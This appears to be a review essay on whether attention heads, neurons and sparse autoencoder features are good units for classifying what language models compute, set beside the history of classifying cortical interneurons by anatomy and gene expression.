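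Mudarisov and colleagues call the rule parameter-free because it has no cutoff to tune, but it still draws borders between categories. If the first token wins at 51% of positions and another token at 49%, the head is a mixer, and a small change in the text could make it a reset head. The names have also changed meaning, since heads dominated by the first token were reset heads in an earlier version of the paper but are mixers under the revised rule.

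The researchers also tested whether the types, as first defined, could help identify unimportant heads to remove. In Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, removing heads based on their type did less damage than removing them at random. But it did not consistently beat using simpler measures, such as a head's attention to the last token or how widely it spreads its attention. The types therefore carry some information about a head's importance, but a single continuous score often carries as much or more.

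An average for a whole type of head can also mislead. Removing one first-layer reset head in Gemma-7B raised the loss by 79.78, while removing any other head raised it by no more than 1.68. That one head makes the average reset head in Gemma-7B look important, although the median effect of removing a reset head is close to zero.

### Heads that change category during training

A head can also change its role within a single training run. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of a task. If a prompt contains pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", the function-vector heads pass on information that helps the model give the opposite of the next word.

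To score a head, the researchers averaged its output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The function-vector score is how much this replacement raised the probability of the correct answer, averaged over 37 tasks.

A study of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters compared the top 2% of heads on each of two scores. The two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Two random sets of this size would share about 2% of their members, so 5–15% is more than chance would produce. Zero overlap means little in a model with 144 heads, where each set has only about three members.

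Heads' induction and function-vector scores are related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. Removing heads gives better evidence that the two types differ. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks taught by examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads hurt performance considerably.

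Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight stages of training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had earlier scored as high on induction as the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

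Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. Induction may help some heads learn a more effective mechanism, after which they stop performing induction. Alternatively, these heads may be polysemantic and perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall because their attention has become more varied. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, partly because function-vector heads without high induction scores still matter a great deal. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every head needs to pass through an induction stage. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

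Roles seem to be more stable in a very small model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) followed induction heads in a model with 14 million parameters and changed the training data to strengthen or weaken them. The heads kept their copying behaviour throughout, and other heads did not develop it. This could be consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's result. They found very low function-vector scores even in Pythia-70M, so a smaller model may have no function-vector role for its induction heads to take on.

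### The level of detail that recurs

The evidence for recurrence is strongest for previous-token and induction heads. Researchers have found both in many models, using tests that a model could fail, and both appear early in training. There is also reason to expect them together, because induction depends on information about the previous token.

Function-vector heads appear less consistently across models. Their scores were very low in Llama-2-7B as well as in Pythia-70M, so small model size is not the only reason for low scores. Nobody has yet shown that the same division into retriever, mixer and reset types appears across refits of one model.

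For the best-supported categories, the same role recurs and develops at roughly the same point in training, but even then the exact layer, the number of heads that share the role and their full attention patterns can all differ. Researchers can therefore expect to find induction heads in a new language model, but they have to locate them again. A label given early in training may also no longer fit the finished model.

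## Are neurons and learned features better units to classify than heads?

Most heads fit no single category well, and some do several unrelated jobs. The head may be the wrong unit to classify. Engineers divide attention into heads when they design a model, but training doesn't force each head to do only one job. Some researchers classify neurons instead, which are smaller but also part of the design. Others use an algorithm to learn new units from the model's activations or weights.

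### Neurons that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that reappear when a model is trained again. They ran five refits of GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one refit with those of every neuron in the others. To allow for good matches that arise by chance, they subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons:

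excess correlation = average over the other refits of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the cutoff, so the exact percentages mean little. But the baseline makes the result easier to interpret than Bali and colleagues' stability scores for heads, which have no baseline.

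The researchers called these neurons universal, inspected many by eye and then wrote several hundred yes-or-no tests, such as "does this token contain a digit?" Each test's score was the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that disappears once the answer is known. They described these main families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or word fragment; a subclass responds to single letters |
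| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as a comma |
| Position | How far into the text the token is |
| Syntax | Plurals, negation, verb forms and similar |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Canada |

These categories are hand-made, and the list depends on which tests someone thought to write. After the researchers came across one neuron that responded to a comma in the previous token, they shifted all their labels by one token and found many more previous-token neurons. They also expect they missed many semantic neurons, because topics are hard to test for automatically.

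Sorting neurons by their output weights produced a more consistent pattern. Some neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years, and others lower them. In all five refits, the first kind became more common after the middle of the model, but the second kind outnumbered it near the end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. As with heads, a role can recur reliably even though few individual neurons do.

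Another family of neurons controls how much attention a head gives to the opening marker. When the researchers removed one neuron's contribution to the input of head L5H0 in GPT-2 medium, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. Whether that head looks like a sink therefore depends partly on a neuron in an earlier layer, so classifying heads in isolation can be misleading.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked five GPT-2 models through training. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and removing them significantly raised the loss. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, so the fairest comparison would be with removing other neurons with equally large weights. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that for most behaviours, individual neurons are not the right unit either.

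### Splitting, absorption and composition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need predefined categories, but the researcher chooses how many features its dictionary holds and how many can be active at once. Both choices affect which features it learns.

In one example of feature splitting, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64.

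In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "starts with L" and another for the word "lion". Both apply to "lion", but the SAE can activate one fewer feature by also storing the first-letter information in the "lion" feature. The general feature then stays off for "lion", although its label implies that it should be on.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both effects with probes, simple classifiers that predict a token's first letter from a few SAE features. If a second feature made the probe much more accurate, the researchers counted the letter as split. In one dictionary, this happened for L but not for N. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries, and absorption was more common in larger or sparser ones.

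Larger dictionaries can also combine features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine features can give every combination its own feature and describe the blue square with just one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it obscures that colour and shape vary separately.

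In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features of any SAE form a complete list of units that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Better reconstruction of the activations meant that the smaller SAE had been missing information, while worse reconstruction meant that it now represented the same information twice.

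Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, about twice as much as the larger SAE's.

To see whether features could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a larger dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model that saw only descriptions of these parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so they missed much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Leask and colleagues doubt that a larger dictionary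 would solve the problem and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes for each task.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries of different sizes may still recover the same underlying features. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few items on a fixed list. Under that assumption and some conditions on the data, they prove that an SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common items first and adds rarer ones as its dictionary gets larger.

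Their intuition comes from how people choose words. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could invent one word for the pair, but would then need an awkward phrase for a tree alone. Two separate words usually work better.

The theory predicts that a general feature that disappears because it has split should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its narrower versions. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. For hierarchies such as species and places, the largest or second-largest dictionary recovered each level best, and some general features did disappear and return.

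This is good evidence that features do not simply become narrower as dictionaries grow. The theory also predicts that small dictionaries will be incomplete, which matches part of Leask and colleagues' result. The two groups disagree about whether features in large dictionaries are compounds. Peng and colleagues attribute such compounds partly to unsuitable sparsity, but a researcher who doesn't know the true list can't directly check which sparsity is right. Peng and colleagues also used embedding models in their tests, so the same pattern may not hold inside a model that generates text.

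### The same data, different features

Two training runs with identical settings can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They matched the features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

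Other researchers have used similar rules. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared only their decoder vectors. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a tiny dictionary to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning.

| Model | Features in dictionary | Average share found again in another run |
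|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The rows differ in more than size, but Paulo and Belrose also varied one setting at a time. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. An older type of SAE was more consistent than the newer type they mainly used. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

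In both studies, the features fell largely into two groups. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between. Removing the reproducible features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often.

An unstable feature may still capture real structure in the model. Suppose a model stores some information in a four-dimensional space. One SAE represents it with four perpendicular directions, and another uses four equal mixtures of those directions with different signs. The cosine similarity between any direction in one set and any direction in the other is 0.5 or −0.5, so no features count as a match, yet both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens, since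 the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space even though the individual directions differed. Matching features one by one therefore underestimates how much two dictionaries have in common.

### Names for learned features

An SAE returns numbered features without names. To name one, a person or a language model usually reads the texts that activate it most and writes a description. Paulo and Belrose scored each description by having a language model use it to distinguish 100 texts that activate the feature from 100 that don't. The average score was 0.72 out of 1.

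A good label doesn't show that a feature is reproducible. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87, but its closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite earlier research in which SAEs produced plausible labels for transformers with random weights.

The result also depends on who or what writes the label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trained a model to describe features and compared its labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. On one measure, the new labels scored 68 and the existing ones 49 for features in the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Reading the top examples has some of the same problems as hand-made categories, because a reader can miss a pattern they aren't looking for.

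### Features as slices of a curve

Some quantities a model tracks, such as age or temperature, vary continuously, but a dictionary has to describe them with a limited number of separate features.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude Haiku 3.5 decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line. The researchers found ten features for this count, each active over a range. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and the next between about 45 and 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts.

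They then averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a smooth, twisting curve, or one-dimensional manifold, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features mark ranges along the curve, as "thirties" and "forties" mark ranges of age.

The curve also affects the model's behaviour. The researchers could change whether the model started a new line by replacing the part of the vector in those six dimensions with the average for a different count. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

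The same ten features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, so the stable features in other studies may also be slices of a continuum.

The study is also relevant to whether heads are the right unit to classify. Each important head in the first layer adds a nearly straight line, and only their sum is curved. Five of these heads together predict the count well (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads across two layers do slightly better (0.97). The heads represent the count jointly, although the researchers could still describe what each one contributes.

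Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents years, weekdays, colours and temperatures as similar curves and surfaces. Some year features responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The SAEs spread each curve over more features than its number of dimensions required. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training runs produce different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve among features.

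### Clustering the features

If individual features are slices of something larger, groups of features may be better units to classify. Barez and colleagues note that broad clusters of related features may be more consistent between training runs than individual features.

The obvious method is to group features that point in similar directions or are active together. But a feature for Monday and a feature for Tuesday are rarely active on the same token, although they belong to the same cycle. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to the pattern of active features:

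p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The term hᵢ reflects how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j. A strong link counts as a reason to group two features, whether it is positive or negative.

The researchers tested this on nine features they already knew belonged to colours, weekdays or temperatures. The Ising links and a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is both separated the three groups clearly, but ordinary correlation and similarity of direction did not. This test was very small, but the method also recovered colours and temperatures from a full dictionary and found an unexpected group concerning measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method a workaround,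 because features that respond to several things blur the links.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) clustered features by ordinary correlation in a model that drives a car. It linked features whose correlation exceeded 0.35 and kept connected groups of three or more, which left four clusters of 27 to 64 features. A second algorithm put 94.3% of the features in the same clusters, but both algorithms used the same activations, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the divisions are real. The clusters also corresponded to the planned route and the car's speed, which is better evidence because the researchers had used neither to form the clusters. Since speed is continuous, a cluster linked to it could still be a slice of a continuum rather than a distinct group.

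### Splitting the weights

SAEs describe a model's activations, but another approach divides up the weights that compute them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece detects one direction, V_c, and writes another, U_c. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. Training rewards using few pieces and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or completely removed. To make this test strict, the algorithm searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

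About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. In separate runs, the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This method seems to avoid feature splitting, at least in the models they have tried. An SAE can learn a narrow feature that switches on only where it helps, but this method may switch unneeded pieces back on at any time, so redundant ones would spoil the output.

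Most of the pieces in the attention layers spread across several heads. One head, L1H1, is an obvious previous-token head and gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. But this behaviour comes largely from one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights, which both extend into other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown it. The heads seem to copy different information from those tokens, so they are not duplicates.

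The same query piece also pairs with a different key piece to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks. So a piece, like a head, can take part in more than one behaviour. Other pieces are more local. One that helps detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are" lies mainly in two heads.

The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8–12% of its training. The output also breaks down if the search for damaging combinations runs long enough. People or language models still have to name the pieces, and the automatic labels left out the fact that two pieces respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text.

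*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits heads, without combining them, by breaking each head's attention into contributions from separate directions in its weights. As training went on, fewer directions were generally needed to account for the attention of heads that Pythia uses in the name task. This suggests that training organises a head into smaller parts, though the test covered only heads that researchers had already linked to one task.

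### Useful without being unique

Like Williams and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as a practical way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model actually uses. Two different dictionaries can support equally accurate predictions, just as two maps with different grids can give the same distance between towns.

The study of line breaks supports this view. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the mechanism without learned features and made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. The features led them to the character count, although the curve later described it more simply.

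A single feature may be too small a unit for changing a model's behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually along a curve between the average positions for two weekdays, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. They argue that strengthening a single feature can push the activations off this curve, into a region the model does not normally use.

Uniqueness matters more when someone wants to show that a model lacks something. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that a complete list of features could establish, for example, that a model will never lie. But if a third of the features in one dictionary are missing from eight others, failing to find a deception feature is weak evidence that the model has no concept of deception.

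Combining features from several runs would help. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE. But selecting for reproducibility favours features that are often active, and the features left out may be needed to find rare, dangerous behaviour.

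## What happened when experts and gene expression were used to sort brain cells?

Neuroscientists have sorted brain cells into types for more than a century, first by eye and more recently by clustering measurements. They have long disagreed about how to classify cortical interneurons, nerve cells whose axons (the fibres that carry a cell's output) stay within the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Most inhibit other neurons by releasing a chemical called GABA. Mao and Staiger (2024), in *Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification*, estimate that these inhibitory cells make up only 15–20% of cortical neurons but vary more than the others in shape, chemistry and firing.

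Experts who looked at the same pictures of these cells disagreed about most of the traditional types. Researchers have since found clear broad families by measuring gene expression, which is how active each gene is in a cell, but they still disagree about how finely to divide those families.

### Why laboratories used names differently

The traditional names describe what a cell looks like. A chandelier cell's axon ends in short vertical rows that resemble candlesticks, and a Martinotti cell's axon climbs towards the surface of the brain. But DeFelipe, López-Cruz and colleagues (2013) explain in *New insights into the classification and nomenclature of cortical GABAergic interneurons* that some names had no settled meaning. Some researchers used "double bouquet cell" for any neuron with two opposite tufts of dendrites, the branches that receive input. Others reserved it for cells whose axons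 hang in tight bundles like a horse's tail, whatever their dendrites looked like. Many researchers used stains that show the dendrites but not the whole axon, so they could not check the second definition.

In 2005, researchers met in Petilla, the Spanish home town of the neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, to agree on common terms. The resulting paper, *Petilla terminology* (2008), standardises the words for a cell's anatomy, firing and molecular markers, which are substances that only some cells make. It leaves the classification of cells for later.

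These features divide the cells differently. Chandelier cells and basket cells, for example, connect to different parts of their target neurons, but both can contain the protein parvalbumin. Most laboratories concentrated on one kind of feature, and DeFelipe and colleagues point out that each kind has problems. Anatomists often have to identify which part of the target cell an axon contacts. Firing patterns depend on experimental conditions, and nobody knew what most of the common markers did.

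Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues (2020), in *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types*, add that the datasets were too small, with at most a few hundred cells. Researchers also could not agree on which kind of feature should take priority. As a result, even with common terms, laboratories went on giving the same name to cells with different shapes.

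### Sorting 320 cells by eye

DeFelipe and colleagues then measured how much experts disagreed. They built a website with pictures of 320 interneurons from six species, including mice, cats and humans. Mihaljević, Benavides-Piccione and colleagues (2019) later published the full dataset in *Classification of GABAergic interneurons by leading neuroscientists*. The dataset contains answers from 48 neuroscientists, 42 of whom classified every cell.

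For each cell, the experts chose one of nine named types or "other", which let them write in a different name. They also answered simpler questions, such as whether the axon stayed within one layer of the cortex. Agreement was above 0.7 on each of the simpler questions but below 0.5 on the cell's type.

Raw agreement can mislead, because people agree more often by chance when there are few options or when one answer is very common. DeFelipe and colleagues therefore also used measures of this form:

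corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

One question was whether the picture was complete enough to classify the cell. If experts say yes for 90% of cells, two of them would agree 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). This question had the highest raw agreement but the lowest agreement after correcting for chance. Agreement on the cell's type remained low after correction, and the highest corrected agreement was on whether an axon went up, down or both ways.

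The experts agreed well on chandelier and Martinotti cells but poorly on most other types. They also wrote in 251 distinct alternative names, many without a definition. One expert assigned 38 cells to a type that had neither a name nor a definition.

Problems with the website may have caused some of the disagreement. It showed ten of the 320 cells upside down, which matters when the direction of the axon helps define a type. It also gave the wrong brain area for 43 cells and no layer for 30. The ten inverted cells are too few to explain the low agreement on most types.

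No expert saw the same cell twice during the experiment, so Mihaljević and colleagues measured consistency another way. Four of the experts had already classified some of the cells in their own papers, and their new labels matched the old ones for 91 of 104 cells. This is encouraging because they probably had more information the first time, such as recordings of the cell's firing. But the comparison used only four broad labels and counted any of three basket-like types as a match for "basket", so it doesn't show whether an expert would consistently tell a large basket cell from a common one.

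DeFelipe and colleagues found less consistency among the 79 cells they had scanned from publications. In the experiment, authors often gave their own cells a different label from the one they had published. They had published some cells as neurogliaform, a type with a small, dense axon, but now thought these cells were too incomplete to classify.

Experts rarely agreed about large basket cells, yet a majority chose that label for some of the pictures. We would expect this if the category has clear examples but no agreed boundary. The pictures alone could not show whether the cells themselves had no sharp boundary with other types, or whether they differed in some property that the experts could not see.

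### From a cell to a tree of clusters

Gene expression offered a way to measure thousands of properties in every cell. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, and together these copies form its transcriptome. Groups of cells with similar transcriptomes are called transcriptomic types. Researchers find them roughly as follows:

1. Isolate single cells or their nuclei, and copy the RNA from each into DNA, which is easier to sequence.
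2. Read short stretches of this DNA and match each one to a gene.
3. Count the matches, which gives a list of thousands of numbers for each cell.
4. Adjust the counts for technical differences, select the genes that vary most between cells, and cluster the cells.
5. Repeatedly join the most similar clusters to form a tree.

Yuste and colleagues describe the tree for the cortex. Its first branches separate neurons from other cells and excitatory neurons from inhibitory ones. The inhibitory branch then divides largely by where in the embryonic brain the cells were born. Developmental biologists had already found these birthplaces by other methods, so the match is good evidence for the upper branches. A shared origin could also be the sort of mechanism that Boyd's account of natural kinds requires. Reptiles have the same major classes of inhibitory neuron as mammals, which is further evidence.

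Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any data, even data that vary continuously, so the lower branches need separate evidence. Researchers also decide how far down the tree to keep dividing cells into types. By 2024, according to Mao and Staiger, they had divided the inhibitory neurons of the mouse cortex into about 60 transcriptomic types.

### A major group that earlier markers had missed

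Before this work, most research on interneurons relied on three markers: parvalbumin, somatostatin and vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP). Geneticists had bred mice in which researchers could label or control the cells that make each marker. This made the three groups easy to study but left out cells with none of the markers.

Machold, Dellal and colleagues (2023), in *Id2 GABAergic interneurons comprise a neglected fourth major group*, searched published gene-expression data for a marker shared by the interneurons that lacked the three established markers. They found that the gene Id2 was highly active in these cells. Excitatory neurons and other brain cells also use Id2, so the researchers combined it with a second genetic switch that works only in interneurons. In one sensory area of the mouse cortex, this combination labelled 680 of 3,812 interneurons, or 18%, compared with about 12%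 for the VIP group. More than 95% of the labelled cells were distinct from the three established groups.

Like the "multigram" heads, the Id2 group began as a leftover category. It held the cells that lacked the usual markers. Outside the top layer of the cortex, however, most of them share traits with neurogliaform cells. In layers 2 to 5, 87% made a substance typical of that type, and 64 of the 76 cells that the researchers tested there had its typical delayed firing. In the top layer, only 29% made the substance, and the rest belong to other types.

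"Id2 interneuron" therefore covers one fairly uniform type and several others. Anatomists already knew about neurogliaform cells, which were one of the nine named options in the 2013 experiment. Gene expression let researchers find and label the larger group, and measure how much of the interneuron population earlier studies had neglected.

### Genes, shape and firing in the same cells

A division based on gene expression would mean more if it also predicted how cells look and behave. Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) tested this with Patch-seq in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*. They attached a fine glass pipette to a neuron in a slice of brain, injected current and recorded how the cell fired. The pipette also filled the cell with a dye that later revealed its shape. Finally, they drew out some of the cell's contents and sequenced the RNA.

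The researchers assigned each cell to one of 90 transcriptomic types from a separate dataset, choosing the type whose average gene expression was most like the cell's. They analysed 1,227 neurons, which covered 77 of the 90 types, and reconstructed the shapes of about half the neurons.

The broad cell families were mostly distinct. Scala and colleagues could usually predict a cell's family from the ten cells with the most similar firing, although two excitatory families overlapped strongly. Combining firing with shape separated the families best. These results strongly support the families, because the transcriptomic types came from gene expression alone.

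Within a family, the types often blended into one another. Among VIP cells, how fast a cell's voltage responds to current changed gradually from one type to the next. Some parvalbumin cells had small, bushy axons, others had axons that spread widely or extended vertically, and some had shapes in between. These intermediate shapes would help explain why the experts in 2013 could not agree on basket cells. The experts had agreed on chandelier cells, which were clearly distinct from the other parvalbumin cells in gene expression.

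Scala and colleagues also compared 200 pairs of types within the same family. Types with more similar gene expression tended to have more similar firing, with a correlation of 0.60. This is consistent with a continuum but does not rule out discrete types, since discrete types can also be more or less alike.

Variation inside a single type is more informative. In one VIP type, the researchers measured how far a cell's voltage rebounded after a negative current. The cells with low rebound had gene expression similar to that of a neighbouring type, which also had low rebound. If the two types were discrete and internally uniform, there would be no reason to expect the low-rebound cells in one to be closer to the other in gene expression.

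Measurement errors could make the borders look more blurred than they are. Patch-seq recordings are technically difficult, and a cell near a border may receive the wrong label. Scala and colleagues accept that some of the variation could have technical causes, but they found similar patterns in several families and in follow-up recordings at body temperature. In their comparison, the tree of cell types is less like an olive tree, whose leaves are small and numerous, than like a banana tree, which has only a handful of big leaves. Each family is a separate leaf, and cells vary continuously within it.

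### From 3 somatostatin types to 73

If cells vary continuously within a family, larger datasets may simply let researchers divide it more finely. In *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy*, Agmon and Barth (2024) review a decade of studies in which the number of proposed types in one family rose from 3 to 73.

| Tissue studied | Somatostatin types | Types found in the neocortex |
|---|---|---|
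| An early large study | 3 | – |
| Visual cortex | 6 | 6 |
| Visual and motor cortex | About 20 | About 20 |
| Cortex and hippocampus | 45 | 31 |
| Whole brain | 73 | 38 |

Most of these studies concern the neocortex, the six-layered part of the cortex. The hippocampus is a neighbouring structure. The last two rows include cells from outside the neocortex, so they overstate how finely researchers have divided it. The total rose by 28 between those two studies, but the number in the neocortex rose by only about seven.

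Agmon and Barth, who study these cells in the laboratory, still think the division has gone too far. They want a classification that makes their results less complex, but dividing the cells in an experiment into 73 types, or even 38, makes them more complex. The newest types also have numbers instead of descriptive names, and nobody has reported differences in function between the finest ones. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem with feature splitting in sparse autoencoders.

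The extra clusters may also reflect something other than cell type. Agmon and Barth suggest that small differences in gene expression could come from a cell's position in the cortex, the state of the brain when researchers collected the cell, or the cell's recent activity.

They recommend stopping at "supertypes", a level between the family and the finest types. The study of cortex and hippocampus had ten supertypes in the neocortex, and the whole-brain study had 12, counting a group that it moved to another family. The supertypes therefore changed much less than the clusters below them. They also match reasonably well with 13 somatostatin types that another research team defined by combining gene expression, shape and firing. This agreement is only partly independent because both classifications use gene expression.

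Categories that are too broad can also cause problems. More than 560 studies have used a line of mice in which researchers can label or control all somatostatin cells together. Agmon and Barth cite evidence that different groups of these cells can play opposing roles in behaviour. An experiment that switches all the cells on or off at once could miss both effects.

More data can remove a division between cell types as well as add one. Mao and Staiger report that cells from the motor and visual cortex, which are far apart, seem to belong to different types when researchers compare only those two areas. Across the whole cortex, the difference looks more like a gradual change. The original gap appeared at least partly because researchers had not sampled the rest of the cortex.

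### The case for fine types

Yuste and colleagues defend a classification based on gene expression, including its finer branches. They argue on practical grounds that researchers can use the method to measure very large numbers of cells in the same way and compare them across organs and species. It also identifies genes that researchers can use to label or control a particular cell type. If a disease involves certain genes, the classification can show which cells use them.

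They also argue that genes help to produce a cell's shape and behaviour, so differences in gene expression should often predict other differences. The best example comes from the retina, at the back of the eye. Gene expression, recordings of activity and electron microscopy all sort mouse bipolar cells, which pass signals through the retina, into essentially the same 15 types. Fine-grained types based on gene expression can therefore be real types, at least in some tissues.

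The cortex has a few similar cases. Scala and colleagues found that two previously described kinds of Martinotti cell corresponded to different transcriptomic types. The experts in 2013 had agreed on Martinotti cells as a group, but a category can contain real divisions even when experts agree on it.

In other cases, gene expression misses a difference between cells or marks one with no known counterpart in their other properties. Mao and Staiger describe neurons in the visual cortex that send their axons to two different areas but form a single genetic cluster. Yuste and colleagues acknowledge that the match between gene expression and other properties is much better established for the major branches than for the finest ones. Researchers can match broader groups between humans and mice, but often not the finest types.

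A tree at least lets researchers choose a level of detail. They can combine the smallest branches if they find them unhelpful, but they cannot recover the finer information later if they recorded only "somatostatin cell". This is a good reason to collect detailed data and keep the fine labels, but it does not show that each label corresponds to a discrete type.

Yuste and colleagues propose giving each cell a probability of belonging to each type. Some types would have clear limits, and others would overlap.

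### Degrees of membership

Battaglia, Karagiannis and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond the frontiers of neuronal types*, had already tried a version of this idea. They studied 200 neurons from the rat cortex, using 43 measurements of each cell's position, firing and molecular markers. Their method, fuzzy c-means, resembles k-means but lets a cell belong partly to several types. Its membership in type A is:

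m(A) = 1 / Σₖ [d(A) / d(k)]^(2/(μ − 1))

Here d(k) is the distance from the cell to the centre of type k, and the sum runs over all the types. A cell's memberships add up to 1. The researcher sets the fuzziness, μ, which must be greater than 1. Values of μ close to 1 give nearly all-or-nothing membership, as in k-means.

Battaglia and colleagues used μ = 1.349 for their main results. At this setting, with two types A and B, a cell twice as far from B as from A belongs 98% to A. A cell only 10% farther from B than from A belongs 63% to A and 37% to B. To measure how typical each cell was, they subtracted its second-highest membership from its highest, so the second cell would score 0.26.

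They found one excitatory and four inhibitory types, which they called archetypes. The four inhibitory types were associated with parvalbumin, somatostatin, VIP and neuropeptide Y, respectively. Another 33 cells went into a leftover class called "Unidentified Firing Objects".

Most cells were either clearly typical or clearly atypical, so the archetypes tended to separate, but some cells lay near their borders. Some borders had more of these cells than others, and the one between the parvalbumin and VIP archetypes had none. The method could therefore show that some borders are sharper than others, which an ordinary cluster label would have hidden.

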